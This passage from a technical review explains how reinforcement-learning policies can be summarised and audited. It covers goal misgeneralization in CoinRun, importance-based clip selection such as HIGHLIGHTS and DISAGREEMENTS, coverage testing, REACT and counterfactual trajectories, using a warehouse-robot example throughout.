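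If the action values at C are also 9 and 2, the same formula gives it a weight of 2 − 2 = 0, because the robot takes the worse action and V(s) is therefore 2. The measure finds states where an imitator of a good policy could make a serious mistake, but it can give zero weight to a state where the policy itself makes one. In practice the values are also estimates, and those of a robot that drives on across a wet floor may well be wrong. Organising by consequence improves on organising by frequency, but it depends on accurate estimates of the consequences.

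A summary can also list its exceptions, as in "brakes for obstacles, except on wet floors". This works well if the exceptions are few and someone has already found them, but it makes the summary longer. When Terra and colleagues raised the number of levels per measurement from two to six, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.8%, but the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 21. The list also leaves out any exceptions nobody has found yet, and a reader may assume it is complete.

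Many failures are common. Admoni and colleagues trained one agent that could see only a 3-by-3 patch of squares, and it failed in 23% of episodes, which would be obvious from any average. But the argument requires only that some serious harm is rare, as with C starts. Training may make this more likely, because removing common and costly failures increases the agent's reward the most.

The argument therefore works against summaries based only on frequency. It is weaker against summaries that are organised by consequence or include exceptions, but producing those requires judging or estimating in advance what matters.

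### CoinRun: a wrong goal behind good scores

A well-known experiment using CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows how this recognition can fail. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates as many levels as the researcher wants, and with enough levels and training time, agents learn a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels. Such an agent does extremely well on new levels, which is the usual test, and the natural summary is that it has learned to fetch the coin.

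Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which on every training level earned the same reward as fetching the coin. The summary "fetches the coin" therefore had a perfect agreement score on the training levels, because the cases in which it is wrong had zero probability there.

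Even after the coin moved, a score alone could have hidden the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a scripted policy that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5% because the coin often lay in its path. They think the small difference may come from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes their company's own algorithm, which reached 71.7%, but the comparison between the standard agent and the script does not depend on that algorithm.

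The agent treated similar states alike, since it ran right in all of them, but the observers were wrong about which similarity mattered. Even the summary "runs to the end wall" would have been wrong, because when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

These agents have a component called the critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest near the end wall. Selecting states for a summary by these estimates would not have singled out the moment when the agent runs past a coin either.

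Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but later work shows that some environments need a larger share. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid mazes and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. In one maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so an agent may learn to go to the corner instead. Under standard training, agents in two of the mazes learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals, while 1% was enough in the third.

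They also prove a result that closely parallels the agreement bound. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be optimal on all the other levels. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal can come within 0.01 of a perfect agent's score, and training that stops at "nearly optimal" may produce either agent.

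Abdel Sadek and colleagues then selected training levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return on a level. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents with the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished that goal from the wrong one. The methods failed when such levels were rarer. In the most complex maze, one method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

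It is unclear how often trained agents learn a wrong goal outside such experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) collects further cases, but notes that many were designed to show the problem and so provide little information about how common it is.

Even millions of test levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the fault, but it is easy to find once someone thinks of moving the coin. At the 59.1% success rate reported by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent tested on six levels with randomly placed coins has a better than 95% chance of missing at least one. A person watching can then see whether the agent died on the way or ran past the coin.

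## Important states: moments where the choice of action matters most

A summary can also be a set of clips of the policy acting. Viewers have time for only a few, so researchers often choose clips around *important states* (or critical states), where the agent estimates that its choice of action will greatly change the outcome. For example, whether a car speeds up or slows down slightly matters little on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

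### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest action values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

This equals VIPER's weight in states where the agent takes the best action, so the warehouse robot's scores are again 7 for a fallen box on a dry floor and 0.5 for a clear aisle.

Their algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs in a simulator. For agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, Amir and Amir allowed five clips of 40 steps each and ran 50 games. The algorithm works as follows:

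1. At each step, it lets the policy act and adds the state and action to a rolling record of the last 40 steps.
2. It computes the importance of the state.
3. If one of the five slots is free, the state takes it. If all five are full, the state replaces the least important one in the summary, but only if it is more important.
4. Ten steps later, the algorithm copies the rolling record into the slot. The clip therefore shows 29 steps before the important state and ten after it, because a single action means little without context.
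5. After filling a slot, it considers no other state for the next 50 steps, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

The gap of 50 steps can make the algorithm miss a more important state that comes soon after one it has selected. Suppose the least important state in the summary scores 3, and a ghost closes in so that importance climbs from 4 to 12 over 20 steps. The algorithm selects the state that scores 4, stops recording ten steps later, and skips the state that scores 12. It could avoid this by recording all the games first and selecting states afterwards. Amir and Amir chose to select during the run because it takes less time and memory, and they note that the algorithm is easy to adapt.

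Another problem is that the most important states may all be alike, so a summary of a Pac-Man agent might show five narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This can leave room for states that are less important but different. In Amir and Amir's experiments, people picked the stronger of two Pac-Man agents more often from either kind of summary than from random clips.

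The algorithm always returns the most important states it encountered, even if none of them matters much. If it ran the warehouse robot 50 times, there would be a 58% chance that every run began in a clear aisle, and a 5% chance that any run began with a C start, where the aisle is partly blocked and the floor is wet. A viewer would usually see five clips of an uneventful trip, presented as the robot's most critical moments.

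### Other measures of importance

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give two other definitions. One uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. A state is critical if the *entropy* of these probabilities,

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

is below a chosen threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With three actions, it is 1.10 if each has a probability of one third, and 0.11 if one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. Low entropy means that the policy strongly favours a few actions.

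This definition also suits agents that have no action values, but it requires a policy that acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. A deterministic policy has zero entropy everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return. They still found entropy less reliable than action values, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, a policy can choose randomly among commands above the cap and still turn the wheel by the same amount each time.

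The sign of an entropy score is easy to get wrong. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) selects starting states with high negative entropy, but it gives the formula for ordinary entropy. An auditor who copied the formula and took the highest-scoring states would get those where the policy's action probabilities are closest to uniform.

The other definition of Huang and colleagues uses the gap between the highest action value and the average over all actions. A state is critical if this gap exceeds a threshold, meaning that acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally. Two states with three actions each show how the measures differ:

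| Measure | Values 8, −5 and 7.5 | Values 8, −5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 13 | 13 |
| Highest minus average | 4.5 | 8.67 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 0.5 | 13 |

HIGHLIGHTS treats a state with action values of 8, −5 and 7.5 as equally important to one with values of 8, −5 and −5, because the best and worst values are the same in both. But two of the three actions are good in the first state, and only one is in the second. Subtracting the average value, rather than the worst, from the best reflects this difference. Entropy usually does too. If the policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, its entropy is 0.66 in the first state and almost zero in the second.

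None of the measures is best for every audit. Suppose 99 actions are worth 8 and one is worth −5. The highest-minus-average gap is only 0.13, because a random choice would almost always be safe, while the highest-minus-lowest gap is 13. An auditor worried about a single catastrophic action, however unlikely, would want to see this state. But Amir and Amir acknowledge that their highest-minus-lowest measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. For example, if a car can always swerve into a wall, the measure would rate every moment of driving as critical.

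The scores also depend on how the designer divides up the actions. In the state worth 8, −5 and 7.5, listing the bad action ten times instead of once raises the highest-minus-average gap from 4.5 to 10.9, though the situation is the same. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which used a version of Pac-Man with nine actions, several of them redundant. Their agents ignored the redundant actions and gave them low values, so the researchers measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. That works as long as the duplicates have low values. If the best action had an equally valued duplicate, the gap would be zero even if every other action would kill the agent.

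For agents trained without action values, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the gap between the highest and lowest action values with a measure based on the difference in probability between the two most likely actions. This measure is usually close to the policy's confidence, which differs from how harmful a mistake would be.

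Huang and colleagues also choose among critical states differently from HIGHLIGHTS. They recorded 10,000 steps of a simulated highway driver and kept the 10% with the highest scores. They then sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They measured similarity using the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, so two situations that the network represents similarly tend to share a cluster, even if a person would want to see both.

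### Important, rare and failing states

A state's importance doesn't depend on how often it occurs. If the warehouse robot must turn at the end of every aisle to avoid hitting the wall, the turn is important even though it happens on every trip. A clear aisle with an oddly coloured crate on the shelf may be very rare, but the robot's choice of action there doesn't matter. Importance in this sense is also unrelated to importance sampling.

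A policy may handle an important state perfectly, and it can also be failing in a state where its choice of action no longer matters. If a robot is already skidding and every action is worth −5, the measures based on action values all give zero. The important decision came earlier, when braking could still have helped. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) raises the same problem for simulated driving. A state can count as critical while the car keeps an acceptable distance from the one ahead, and a dangerous state may not count as critical.

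A viewer who sees five clips of fallen boxes may conclude that boxes often fall. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, so that they don't overweight or underweight particular events. A caption such as "blocked aisles occur in about 1 in 100 trips" would do this, but the number has to come from a representative sample.

### Dangers that the agent's estimates miss

The main weakness of all these measures is that they rely on the agent's own estimates or action probabilities. Suppose the warehouse robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that it drives on from C starts although braking would be better. Its estimates must then be wrong at C, but they can be wrong in two ways:

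- It might value driving on at 9.2 and braking at 9. The gap is 0.2, smaller than in a clear aisle, so the state will not make it into the summary.
- It might value driving on at 9 and braking at 2, perhaps because it overestimates the danger of skidding. The gap is 7, the same as for a fallen box on a dry floor, so the state has a good chance of selection, and the viewer can see the robot do the wrong thing.

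Choosing states by importance can therefore expose a confident mistake, but it misses mistakes in states where the estimates show that the choice of action matters little. These missed mistakes should particularly worry an auditor, because a policy whose estimates show no danger has no basis for acting more cautiously. Amir and Amir similarly note that a poorly trained agent's estimates may not identify the states that people consider important. The method may therefore be least reliable for poorly trained agents, which most need checking.

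Huang and colleagues call a danger that the policy overlooks a *false-negative* critical state. Their example is a self-driving car whose policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical. They hope a viewer who sees the policy's critical states will notice that red lights are missing, and will then either take control at red lights or decline to use the car.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this asks a lot of viewers, who have to know the task well and infer from ten examples which other states the policy treats as critical. If the examples don't include a red light, the reason is also unclear. The recorded steps may not have included one, it may have fallen just outside the top 10%, or a more critical state from its cluster may have been shown instead. In an experiment with the video game Pong, participants did not rate a policy with a missing critical state as significantly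 less trustworthy than one with none missing.

The auditor can reduce the problem by getting the estimates elsewhere. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which helps if at least one of them has learned about the danger. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* uses human experts instead. With a simulator, the auditor could measure the gap directly by starting the robot from the same C state 200 times. The robot would be made to brake in half the runs and drive on in the other half, and the auditor would compare the average returns. This comparison doesn't depend on the robot's estimates, but 200 runs per state is too many for every step of every episode, and the auditor has to find a C state first.

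### Extreme moments and policies that look alike

Even with perfect estimates, important states would give an unbalanced picture of the policy. Milani and colleagues object that these measures favour extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing much worse than its best. Seeing these states is useful when the stakes are high, but it doesn't show how the agent's behaviours fit together. The problem grows with the complexity of the environment, because the clips may come from moments too far apart for a viewer to connect. Similarly, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that important states are not necessarily the ones an agent should aim for. In its Pac-Man examples where the player hunts a ghost, the important states are those close to the ghost, so a viewer could learn how the agent behaves there but not how it reaches the ghost.

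The summaries may look the same to someone choosing between two agents. Amitai and Amir (2022) explain in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents will probably rate the same states as important and take the same best action in them. The agents may still differ in many less important states. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell how each agent would have behaved in the other's clips.

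Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, instead looks for states in which the two policies choose different actions. It works on a simulator that can save and restore its state:

1. One agent, the Leader, controls the simulation. At every step, the algorithm asks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do.
2. When their actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps (five in the game Frogger and ten in a highway simulator). The algorithm records where it ends up, restores the simulation to the point of disagreement, and lets the Leader continue.
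3. The algorithm scores each disagreement by how much the states the two agents reach differ in value, then keeps the five highest-scoring pairs of trajectories that don't overlap too much. The viewer sees both agents on the screen at once.
4. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

Scoring the end states removes disagreements that don't matter. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, each assigning a low value to the other's choice, but a few steps later they may be in the same position.

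The two agents' action values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's values to lie between 0 and 1. It then takes each agent's highest rescaled action value in a state as that agent's value for the state, and adds the two agents' state values. If these are 0.9 and 0.8 for the Leader's end state, and 0.3 and 0.4 for the Disagreer's, the score is |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.

This formula works best when the agents agree about what is good. Suppose one car's training rewarded speed and the other's rewarded keeping its distance. Each might give its own end state 0.9 and the other's 0.3. Each end state totals 1.2, so the score is zero, even though the disagreement would show a buyer how the cars' priorities differ. In Amitai and Amir's experiments, the summaries clearly helped people identify the better Frogger player, but helped less consistently with telling highway drivers'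 priorities apart.

DISAGREEMENTS works well for comparing a new version of a policy with an old one. If the old warehouse robot braked on wet floors and the new one doesn't, any C start in the simulations will produce a disagreement. The disagreement's score depends partly on luck, because the new robot gets through about half the time and may then end up in a state as good as the old one's. If neither version brakes, the algorithm finds no disagreement.

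### Ranking whole trajectories

Another response to the problem of disconnected moments is to select entire runs. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the highest-minus-lowest gap at each step by a second term and average the result over the run:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s, a).

Here |τ| is the number of steps, ΔQ(s) is the gap, and R(s, a) is the extra term. They tried several versions of R, including the policy's confidence and the error in its value estimates. The version that worked best measures closeness to the goal by dividing the value of the current state by the value of the goal state.

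The researchers tested the rankings on both good and bad runs, collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land within 1,000 steps. The five runs with the highest average gap had a mean reward of 117, and all lasted the full 1,000 steps. With the closeness term, the top five had a mean reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. The improvement depended on how the term was scaled. When they measured closeness by where the state's value lay within its known range, the top five again lasted all 1,000 steps and had a mean reward of 121.

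Clifford and colleagues wanted to find the best behaviour, and multiplying by closeness to the goal favours successful runs. An auditor looking for faults usually wants unsuccessful runs, but can't simply read from the bottom of the ranking, because a low score can mean either that the run went badly or that little was at stake.

Averaging also makes brief dangers harder to detect. If a 200-step warehouse run has one step with a gap of 7 and a gap of 0.5 everywhere else, its average gap is 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of a run with no danger. Clifford and colleagues add that the method reveals less about a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of similar quality. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

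### States from which a learner could reconstruct the policy

A different approach doesn't ask what is at stake in a state, but how much the state would teach someone about the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose the k pairs of a state and an action from which a learner could reconstruct the policy most accurately. This requires an assumption about how the learner generalises, and they compare two:

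- In *imitation learning*, the learner predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The algorithm builds the summary one example at a time, each time adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the states not shown.
- In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner works out what reward the agent seems to pursue, then predicts the actions that would earn it. Each example rules out some rewards. Braking for a box, for instance, rules out a reward under which collisions cost nothing. The algorithm looks for a small set of trajectories that rules out as many of the wrong rewards as possible.

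A summary made for one kind of learner can be useless to another. In one test, an agent moved around a grid whose squares carried different rewards. The reward-inferring learner correctly predicted 91% of the remaining actions from a summary made for it, but only 20%, no better than chance, from a summary made for the imitating learner. Lage and colleagues chose these two summaries because they showed the pattern clearly, but averages over 75 repetitions mostly showed the same pattern. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), the same researchers found some summaries that worked fairly well for both learners in a small Pac-Man game and a simulation of HIV treatment, but none in the grid. This matters in practice because human viewers used both methods, and the designer of a summary can't be sure which one a given viewer will use.

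The imitation version has an advantage over importance in finding hidden faults, because it needs no action values. An imitating learner that has seen the warehouse robot brake only on dry floors will be wrong at C, like the one-question tree. The algorithm can correct this by showing a C state, even if the robot estimates that its choice of action there makes no difference. Whether the algorithm uses one of its k examples this way depends on how it counts errors. In the grid and Pac-Man tests, Lage and colleagues counted each distinct state once, so a rare situation that covers many distinct states can be included among the examples. If the algorithm weighted states by how often the robot visits them, C would again count for only one start in a thousand.

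The reward-inferring version is less suited to finding mistakes because it assumes the policy is optimal for some reward. If braking is the better action at C, a reward that explains why the robot brakes at B will usually predict braking at C too.

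## Diverse and counterfactual trajectories: covering what the policy might do

Important states come from episodes the policy went through on its own. An auditor may also want to see what the policy would do in situations it rarely or never encounters. *Coverage* is the share of a set of possibilities that a collection of trajectories includes. These possibilities can be the states the policy encounters, the actions it takes in them, or the ways its episodes end.

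### Coverage of states, behaviours and outcomes

Testers cannot count continuous states individually, so they divide each measurement into intervals and count those. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several such measures. One checks whether the tests reach the edges of the range explored in training. Another divides that range into equal intervals and gives the share that the tests reach. A third counts state-action pairs.

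Which gaps a tester finds depends on what the tester counts. Suppose the tester tries the warehouse robot only in a blocked aisle with a dry floor and a clear aisle with a wet one. These tests cover every value of both features but only two of the four combinations, and one of the missing combinations is the dangerous C start. The survey includes a measure that counts pairs and larger combinations, which would reveal the gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty features with ten slices each give 200 single slices, 19,000 pairs and 10²⁰ full combinations. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the count manageable by projecting states into a space with fewer dimensions, but if the projection drops the floor's condition, B and C starts will look the same.

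Behaviour coverage concerns what the policy does. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) measures variety in how the policy handled an episode (the *behaviour space*) rather than in the test inputs, because many different inputs can lead to much the same car crash.

Even measures of behaviour can give different results. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares language-model agents' runs with branches, which are alternative continuations of the same run. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 52.3% of branches late in training had a different sequence of actions from the main run, but only 32.0% contained an action that the main run lacked. About a fifth of the branches therefore only reordered, repeated or left out actions from the main run.

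Outcome coverage concerns what the policy can achieve or get wrong. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a policy k attempts at each starting configuration and reports the share it solves at least once. Suppose one policy always solves half the configurations and never solves the rest, while a second solves every configuration half the time. Both succeed in 50% of episodes, but with ten attempts at each configuration, the first solves half of them and the second solves 99.9%. In the paper's experiments, training with the standard algorithm REINFORCE raised the average success rate, but at large k the policy solved fewer configurations than it had before training.

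An auditor can invert this measure by counting the starts that fail at least once. In ten attempts, a C start has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once, and a B start has about a 10% chance.

### Rare, uncertain and turning-point situations in the record

The easiest way to show more variety is to choose different moments from existing recordings. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose several criteria for this, which they call interestingness elements:

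- *Frequent and infrequent situations* are the states the agent visited most and least often.
- *Certain and uncertain executions* are states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices widely. The measure is the entropy of the choices, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *Minima and maxima* are states whose estimated value is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state the agent moved to next.
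- *Likely sequences* run from a minimum to a maximum along a probable path, and show how the agent gets out of a difficulty.

A viewer can't tell from the criteria alone why a moment qualified. An infrequent state may be an irrelevant corner, a danger the agent has learned to avoid, or a rare event. A C start would qualify if the logs contained one, but so would an aisle with an oddly coloured crate.

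Sequeira and Gervasio also want the clips to differ from each other. When a new candidate appears and all k slots are full, their algorithm keeps the set of k clips with the largest product of the greatest and smallest distances between any pair. Clips at 0, 0.5 and 1 on some scale score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while clips at 0, 0.9 and 1 score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The designer has to choose how to measure distance. For the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, they used the difference in game score, so two quite different deaths at the same score would count as identical.

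Counting visits worked in Frogger because the agents saw only four features with six possible values each, so there were at most 1,296 states. For a robot with cameras, almost every image is new, so the counts would be about equally low for all states. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest replacing the counts with a model of how familiar an input is.

They also found that no single element gave viewers an accurate picture of all three agents they tested, and that a video with one clip of each main kind seemed to confuse people. One of the agents had received a huge penalty in training for falling in the river. It never reached the far bank in 2,000 test games, and none of the elements showed much variety in its behaviour. An auditor would have to place this agent on a log to learn how it would cross the river.

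### REACT: evolving the starting states

*REACT* (Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories; Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) obtains new behaviour by changing where the policy starts. It searches for a small set of starting states that lead to varied trajectories, and judges each trajectory τ by three quantities.

*Local diversity* is the share of the environment's positions that the trajectory visits:

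D_l(τ) = distinct positions in τ / all positions.

A run that wanders scores higher than one that goes straight to its goal.

*Certainty* is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

C(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ π(a | s).

*Global diversity* is the distance from τ to the nearest trajectory in the set T of those already kept, divided by the largest possible distance between two positions:

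D_g(τ, T) = min δ(τ, t) / largest distance, over all other t in T.

To compute δ, the algorithm measures the distance from each point on either trajectory to the nearest point on the other, then averages these distances. In a 9-by-9 grid, two parallel paths of equal length that are three squares apart have δ = 3. Dividing by the largest distance in the grid, which is 11.3 from corner to corner, gives a global diversity of 0.27, whereas an exact duplicate scores zero.

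The fitness score combines the three:

F(τ, T) = D_g(τ, T) + min √[(D_l(τ) − D_l(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²], over all t in T.

Suppose the only kept trajectory has a local diversity of 0.12 and a certainty of 0.90, and a new one has 0.30 and 0.55. The second term is √(0.18² + 0.35²) = 0.39. With a global diversity of 0.27, the new trajectory scores 0.66.

The second term measures how much a trajectory's certainty differs from that of the kept trajectories, whether higher or lower. Altmann and colleagues want trajectories with low certainty, because hesitation may point to weaknesses. But if the set already contains hesitant runs, a confident run scores as highly on this term as a hesitant run would in a set of confident ones. The score therefore favours a mixture, which is more useful for summarising the policy than for finding its faults.

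The search itself is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates:

1. It draws ten random starting positions and writes each as a string of bits.
2. It runs the policy from each start and scores the resulting trajectory.
3. It creates new starts by joining part of one string to part of another, favouring high scorers, and by flipping single bits in copies of existing strings.
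4. It runs and scores the new starts, then keeps the ten highest-scoring starts, old or new.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 40 generations.

The reviewer sees the ten surviving trajectories. Altmann and colleagues chose ten because reviewers get tired and because larger sets included more runs that added little.

### What REACT revealed in gridworlds and on a robot arm

The simplest test used an open grid in which the agent earns 50 points for reaching a target and loses one for each step. Altmann and colleagues trained the policy from a single start and stopped early so that it would still have faults. The policy reached the target from that start, with a return of 34, and random starts also mostly produced high returns. REACT's ten trajectories had a wider and more even range of returns, and some never reached the target. In a second grid, with holes that end the episode, REACT's trajectories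 again included failures, but their range of returns was only slightly wider than that of random starts.

These comparisons favour REACT in one respect, because it selects its ten starts after trying many more, while the random set consists of the ten starts from which the search begins. At the published settings, each generation adds about 13 starts, so a search takes about 530 runs. The open grid has only 81 possible starts, so an auditor could run the policy from all of them and choose the ten most varied results. An evolutionary search becomes useful when there are too many starts to try, and this is where Altmann and colleagues expect random sampling to scale poorly.

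The extended study, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), adds a numerical comparison based on *fidelity*. Here the term means how widely the returns in a set of trajectories are spread, with more weight on longer trajectories, and not the agreement between a summary and a policy discussed earlier. The study compares the combined score with a search that targets fidelity itself, and with random starts. In the robot-arm task, FetchReach, a simulated arm moves its gripper to a target. The scores depend on the scale of the rewards, so they are comparable only within a row.

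| Task and training | Combined score | Search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 35,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 steps | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 steps | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The combined score did best in both grids and with the least-trained arm policy. For the two more mature arm policies, searching for fidelity worked better, and the combined score fell slightly below random starts, though the reported uncertainty ranges overlap. By 150,000 steps the arm succeeded from almost every starting point, so its returns varied little.

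The evidence that maturity caused the change is limited because it comes from three stages of training on one task. The 2024 paper also suggests the opposite. When Altmann and colleagues used the combined score on arm policies trained for up to five million steps, the spread of returns grew with training while the median fell. They suspected that the policy had overfitted, becoming too specialised to its training task. That search varied the target as well as the gripper and kept 30 starts over 1,000 generations, so REACT's results may depend as much on what it can alter as on the policy's maturity.

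In both grids, the search for fidelity achieved less fidelity than random starts, so it is a weak baseline there. The published fidelity formula also compares each return with the average of the returns' *absolute* values. In FetchReach, where no return is above zero, ten identical runs with returns of −2 would therefore score 4 instead of 0. The FetchReach results measure spread only if the researchers' code uses the ordinary average.

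When Altmann and colleagues tested the parts of the score separately, global diversity contributed most to its results. Global diversity alone did slightly better than the combined score in the open grid and for the least-trained arm policy, but slightly worse in the grid with holes. Local diversity alone and certainty alone each produced almost no spread in the grid with holes.

### Leading the policy to a counterfactual state

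REACT places the agent directly at a new start, which is safe in an open grid. In a warehouse, random placement could put the robot inside a shelf or give it a load it could never have picked up. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by having the agent travel to the new state by its own actions:

1. Run the policy in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
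2. Let a second policy, the explorer, take control for a fixed number of steps and lead the agent somewhere unusual.
3. Hand control back to the original policy and let it finish the episode.
4. Show the viewer what it did after the handover.

The state at the handover is a *counterfactual state*, a reachable state that the policy would not normally visit. The idea builds on *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018), which distinguishes states a policy visits by itself, states that only some other policy would reach, and states that no policy can reach without a change to the environment. To get to states of the second kind, the paper proposes using a few random actions, positions recorded from human play, or positions from the middle of another agent's run.

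Frost and colleagues want the explorer to bring the agent to the situations it will face in use. Since nobody knows these in advance, they aim to make every reachable state equally likely. An auditor who knows more can choose a different target, such as states close to those seen in training.

Whether the resulting clips are informative depends on how conditions in use differ from those in training. Frost and colleagues distinguish five changes, given here with warehouse examples:

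| Change | Warehouse example | Do the clips help? |
|---|---|---|
| New but reachable starts | The robot begins its shift in an aisle it seldom entered | Yes |
| Unreachable starts | The robot begins in a cold store that was closed off in training | Unlikely |
| A change the policy barely registers | Someone removes a shelf at the edge of the robot's view | Probably |
| Different physics everywhere | New tyres change every braking distance | Unlikely |
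| Different physics in a few places | One oily patch sends the robot into another aisle | Partly |

The clips can't be used to predict the skid on the oily patch, but they can show what the robot does once it arrives in the other aisle. The experiments covered only new reachable starts, and the other rows are predictions.

A C start shows how restrictive reachability can be. The explorer can drive the robot to a wet aisle only if the building already has one. If the training building is always dry, the auditor has to change the environment. Witty and colleagues did this with a version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by moving along the lines of a grid. They marked one line segment as already completed, which can't happen at the start of a normal game. This should have made the level slightly easier, but the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten.

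A policy's behaviour in reachable states may still provide some evidence about its behaviour in unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained to act well across more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on coincidences, such as a background colour that always accompanies the right action. By the same reasoning, a policy that fails in many counterfactual states has probably learned such coincidences and may well also fail in unfamiliar buildings, although a policy that handles every counterfactual state could still fail there.

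Exploration was easy in Frost and colleagues' experiments, which used a small grid of four connected rooms and a hand-coded explorer that picked a free square at random and walked to it. The counterfactual clips showed the room where the agent would later start, which ordinary clips and clips of critical states never did, but this helped viewers in only one of two tasks. In a real warehouse, someone would have to train the explorer, and if it failed to reach some state, viewers couldn't tell that the state was missing. Policies with memory pose another difficulty because they may respond to the explorer's detour as well as to the place where it ends.

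### Varied positions, impossible starts and false frequencies

REACT's distance measure compares the positions a robot passes through and ignores time, so runs it scores as diverse may show the same behavior. If a robot brakes correctly for a box in ten different aisles, the ten runs score as highly diverse. If it goes down one aisle at walking pace and then at a dangerous speed, the distance between the two runs may be zero. Similarly, for the most mature arm policy, REACT's trajectories covered more of the workspace than the alternatives did, but the arm succeeded in nearly all of them. That is useful evidence of reliability across positions, but it doesn't show how the policy would perform under other conditions, such as with a heavier gripper. An auditor interested in behavior should compare actions, speeds or outcomes instead of positions.

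Some altered starts could never occur in use. If the robot always sets out from its charging dock, an episode that begins halfway down an aisle at full speed may show a failure that no customer will see. A start that is reachable in Frost and colleagues' sense may still never occur in use, because the explorer may get there by a route that the robot's own policy would never choose. The auditor has to ask what else could put the robot there, such as a shove from a forklift or a restart after a power cut. If there is a plausible cause, the failure matters even though no ordinary run would contain it.

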